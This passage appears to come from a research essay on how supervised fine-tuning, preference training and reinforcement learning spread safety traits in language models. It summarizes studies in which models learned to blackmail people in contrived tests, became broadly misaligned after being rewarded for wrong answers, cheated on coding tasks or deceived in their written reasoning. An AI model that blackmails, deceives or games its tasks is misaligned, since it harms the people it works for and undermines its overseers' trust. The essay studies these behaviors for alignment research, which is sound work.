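Google DeepMind's 2026 research update *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* suggests that imitation also produces much of the safety behavior of a large commercial model. The researchers applied Gemini's usual SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only gone through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They compared these models with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two groups scored similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks.

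The result does not separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, and the researchers do not extend it to other model families. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. Negative examples could also have had an indirect effect. If the SFT answers came from a model that had learned from better and worse answers, imitating them could pass on what that model had learned.

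Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* shows how much a student model can learn from a teacher's answers. The researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts that another team had collected for the Olmo model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student blackmailed people in a contrived test and often doubted that the year was 2026, but it mostly did neither when other models answered the same prompts.

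They then tried to remove each behavior by changing a small part of the data. For blackmail, they changed the data for the 540 prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's answer involved role-play. For date confusion, they changed the data for the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date.

| Change to the small set | Effect on the behavior |
|---|---|
| Use another model's answers there and Gemini's elsewhere | Removes it |
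| Use Gemini's answers there and another model's elsewhere | Produces it |
| Drop the prompts and use Gemini's answers elsewhere | Almost none |

Filtering can therefore fail because the remaining answers still lead the student to the same behavior. Replacing the answers works better, perhaps because it shows the student a different way to behave on those prompts. The student imitates the better answers and is not trained against the old ones.

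Persona selection is one of seven hypotheses the researchers consider. The remaining answers might suggest a character that would also blackmail people, or they might contain mild forms of the behavior that the filter missed. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities. They are evidence against a single "Gemini" persona explaining all the traits, because a third trait, negative emotion when users criticized the model, depended little on which teacher wrote the answers.

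### Negatives without fixed pairs

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, both good and bad. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a grader gives each one a score, $r_i$. The method then compares each score with the group's average, $\bar r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here $\text{sd}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. In its simplest form, each update moves the model's parameters in the direction $\sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, which makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The table shows this with made-up scores for four answers to the earlier question about deleting backups.

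| Answer | Score | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to test the newer copy first | 1.0 | 1.51 |
| "Check first that a newer copy works" | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| "It's probably fine" | 0.2 | −0.90 |
| "Yes, delete them all" | 0.2 | −0.90 |

The last two answers act as rejected answers, although nobody has paired them with better ones. The weights add up to zero, so any feature that all four answers share cancels in a log-linear model, as it does in DPO. The model also writes new answers at every step, so the negatives reflect its current mistakes.

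Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, as GPT-4o had after SFT. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, whereas safety training had made little difference with SFT. They suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own answers. Reinforcement learning can reward a persona only if it sometimes appears in those answers, while SFT can introduce it through answers from another source.

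### Reinforcement learning on good traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning to try to make good behavior generalize. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model wrote realistic conversations to test each trait in 12 areas of life, along with criteria for grading the replies. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model had the same starting point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the standard data.

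The trait-trained model averaged 0.607 on new conversations of the same kind, compared with 0.406 for the comparison model. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, which covered topics including deception, cheating, safety and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

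In another run, all the trait data concerned health, but the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating on coding tasks and of deception in its written reasoning. A different model, trained on trait data that excluded health and science, improved on health evaluations. Direct overlap between training and test subjects is therefore unlikely to explain the gains.

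The study shows that a small amount of well-chosen data can have wide effects, but it does not show that negative examples caused them. Both models learned from better and worse answers, and they differed in which behavior was rewarded in 5% of the data. Training a third model by SFT on the highest-scoring answers to the same conversations would show what the low-scoring answers added.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for shared traits behind scores on different evaluations. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between pairs of evaluations was only 0.107. One common factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. This is evidence of some shared tendency, but most of the variation has other causes.

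The trained traits were also harder to undo. Jagadeesh and colleagues report in their summary that prompts urging the model to adopt a harmful persona had less effect after trait training, and that later training on bad medical advice did less damage outside medicine. But the comparison model in the medical test had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so that benefit may not come from the trait data.

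Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models, using GRPO with 16 answers to each prompt. The main results held for GPT-OSS-20B. It improved in areas left out of the training data and on alignment benchmarks, and it resisted harmful persona prompts better. The effects were much weaker in the other models they tried, including a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. The replication supports the original finding but does not show how often the method works.

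### When good examples don't spread

Developers can also try to change a model's expectations about AI by training it on documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, models first trained on such documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

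OpenAI had less success with a similar method. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a training stage between the pretraining and reasoning stages of a model similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the aligned action, another was trained on the same number about AIs that chose the misaligned action, and a third skipped this stage.

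| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | Aligned documents did best and misaligned ones worst |
| Conversations | Both kinds of document did about equally well, and at least as well as none |
| Tasks for an agent | No significant difference on average |

The effect weakened as the tests became less similar to the documents. On one benchmark of concern for people's well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about aligned AIs. The documents explained why each AI had avoided the alternative action, so neither describing an alternative nor giving reasons for avoiding it guarantees wide generalization.

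The persona explanation may explain why the results differed. Many of Anthropic's documents were about Claude itself, while OpenAI's described fictional systems with names such as Astra. A model may learn how such characters behave without adopting their behavior. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a test scenario gave it another name, which fits this explanation. The studies also differed in their data and later training, and OpenAI's study included no safety training after the documents.

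Further training may weaken even a disposition that generalizes widely. De la Fuente and Conmy took two Qwen models that had learned to behave better as agents and trained them further on harmless, unrelated examples. At their worst points, the model trained by SFT alone had lost 88% of its improvement, and the one first trained on documents about the intended values had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

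### Separating the two explanations

Negative examples are not necessary for wide generalization, since imitation alone spread misbehavior from code to conversation and good behavior from advice to action. How far a disposition spreads may depend more on which existing trait the data evokes than on whether the data includes negatives. Negatives could still help, partly by changing which trait the data evokes. If both answers in a pair come from a kind persona, much of their shared kindness cancels in DPO.

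An experiment could vary the two factors separately. In every condition, the model would learn the same safe actions through DPO. The chosen answers would justify those actions either by practical convenience or by concern for the people affected. The rejected answers would be either reckless answers with the same kind of justification as the chosen ones, or random samples drawn from the model throughout training. Pan and colleagues showed that such samples make DPO approximately equal to SFT when $\beta$ is small, so they provide a control without informative negatives. The table shows what each explanation predicts on very different tasks.

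| Reasons in the chosen answers | Rejected answers | If negatives drive the spread | If the evoked trait drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | Random | Narrow | Narrow |
| Practical | Reckless | Wide | Narrow |
| Concern for people | Random | Narrow | Wide |
| Concern for people | Reckless | Wide | Wide |

The tests would have to score the model's actions instead of its words, and include cases where caution is a mistake. Researchers could also track features for the relevant persona during training. If the evoked trait causes the behavior to generalize, the change in those features should predict how far it generalizes in all four conditions, and reversing the change should undo most of the generalization.

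Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If applied to trait training, the method might help show whether a trait grows because the grader rewards it or because it accompanies something else the grader rewards.
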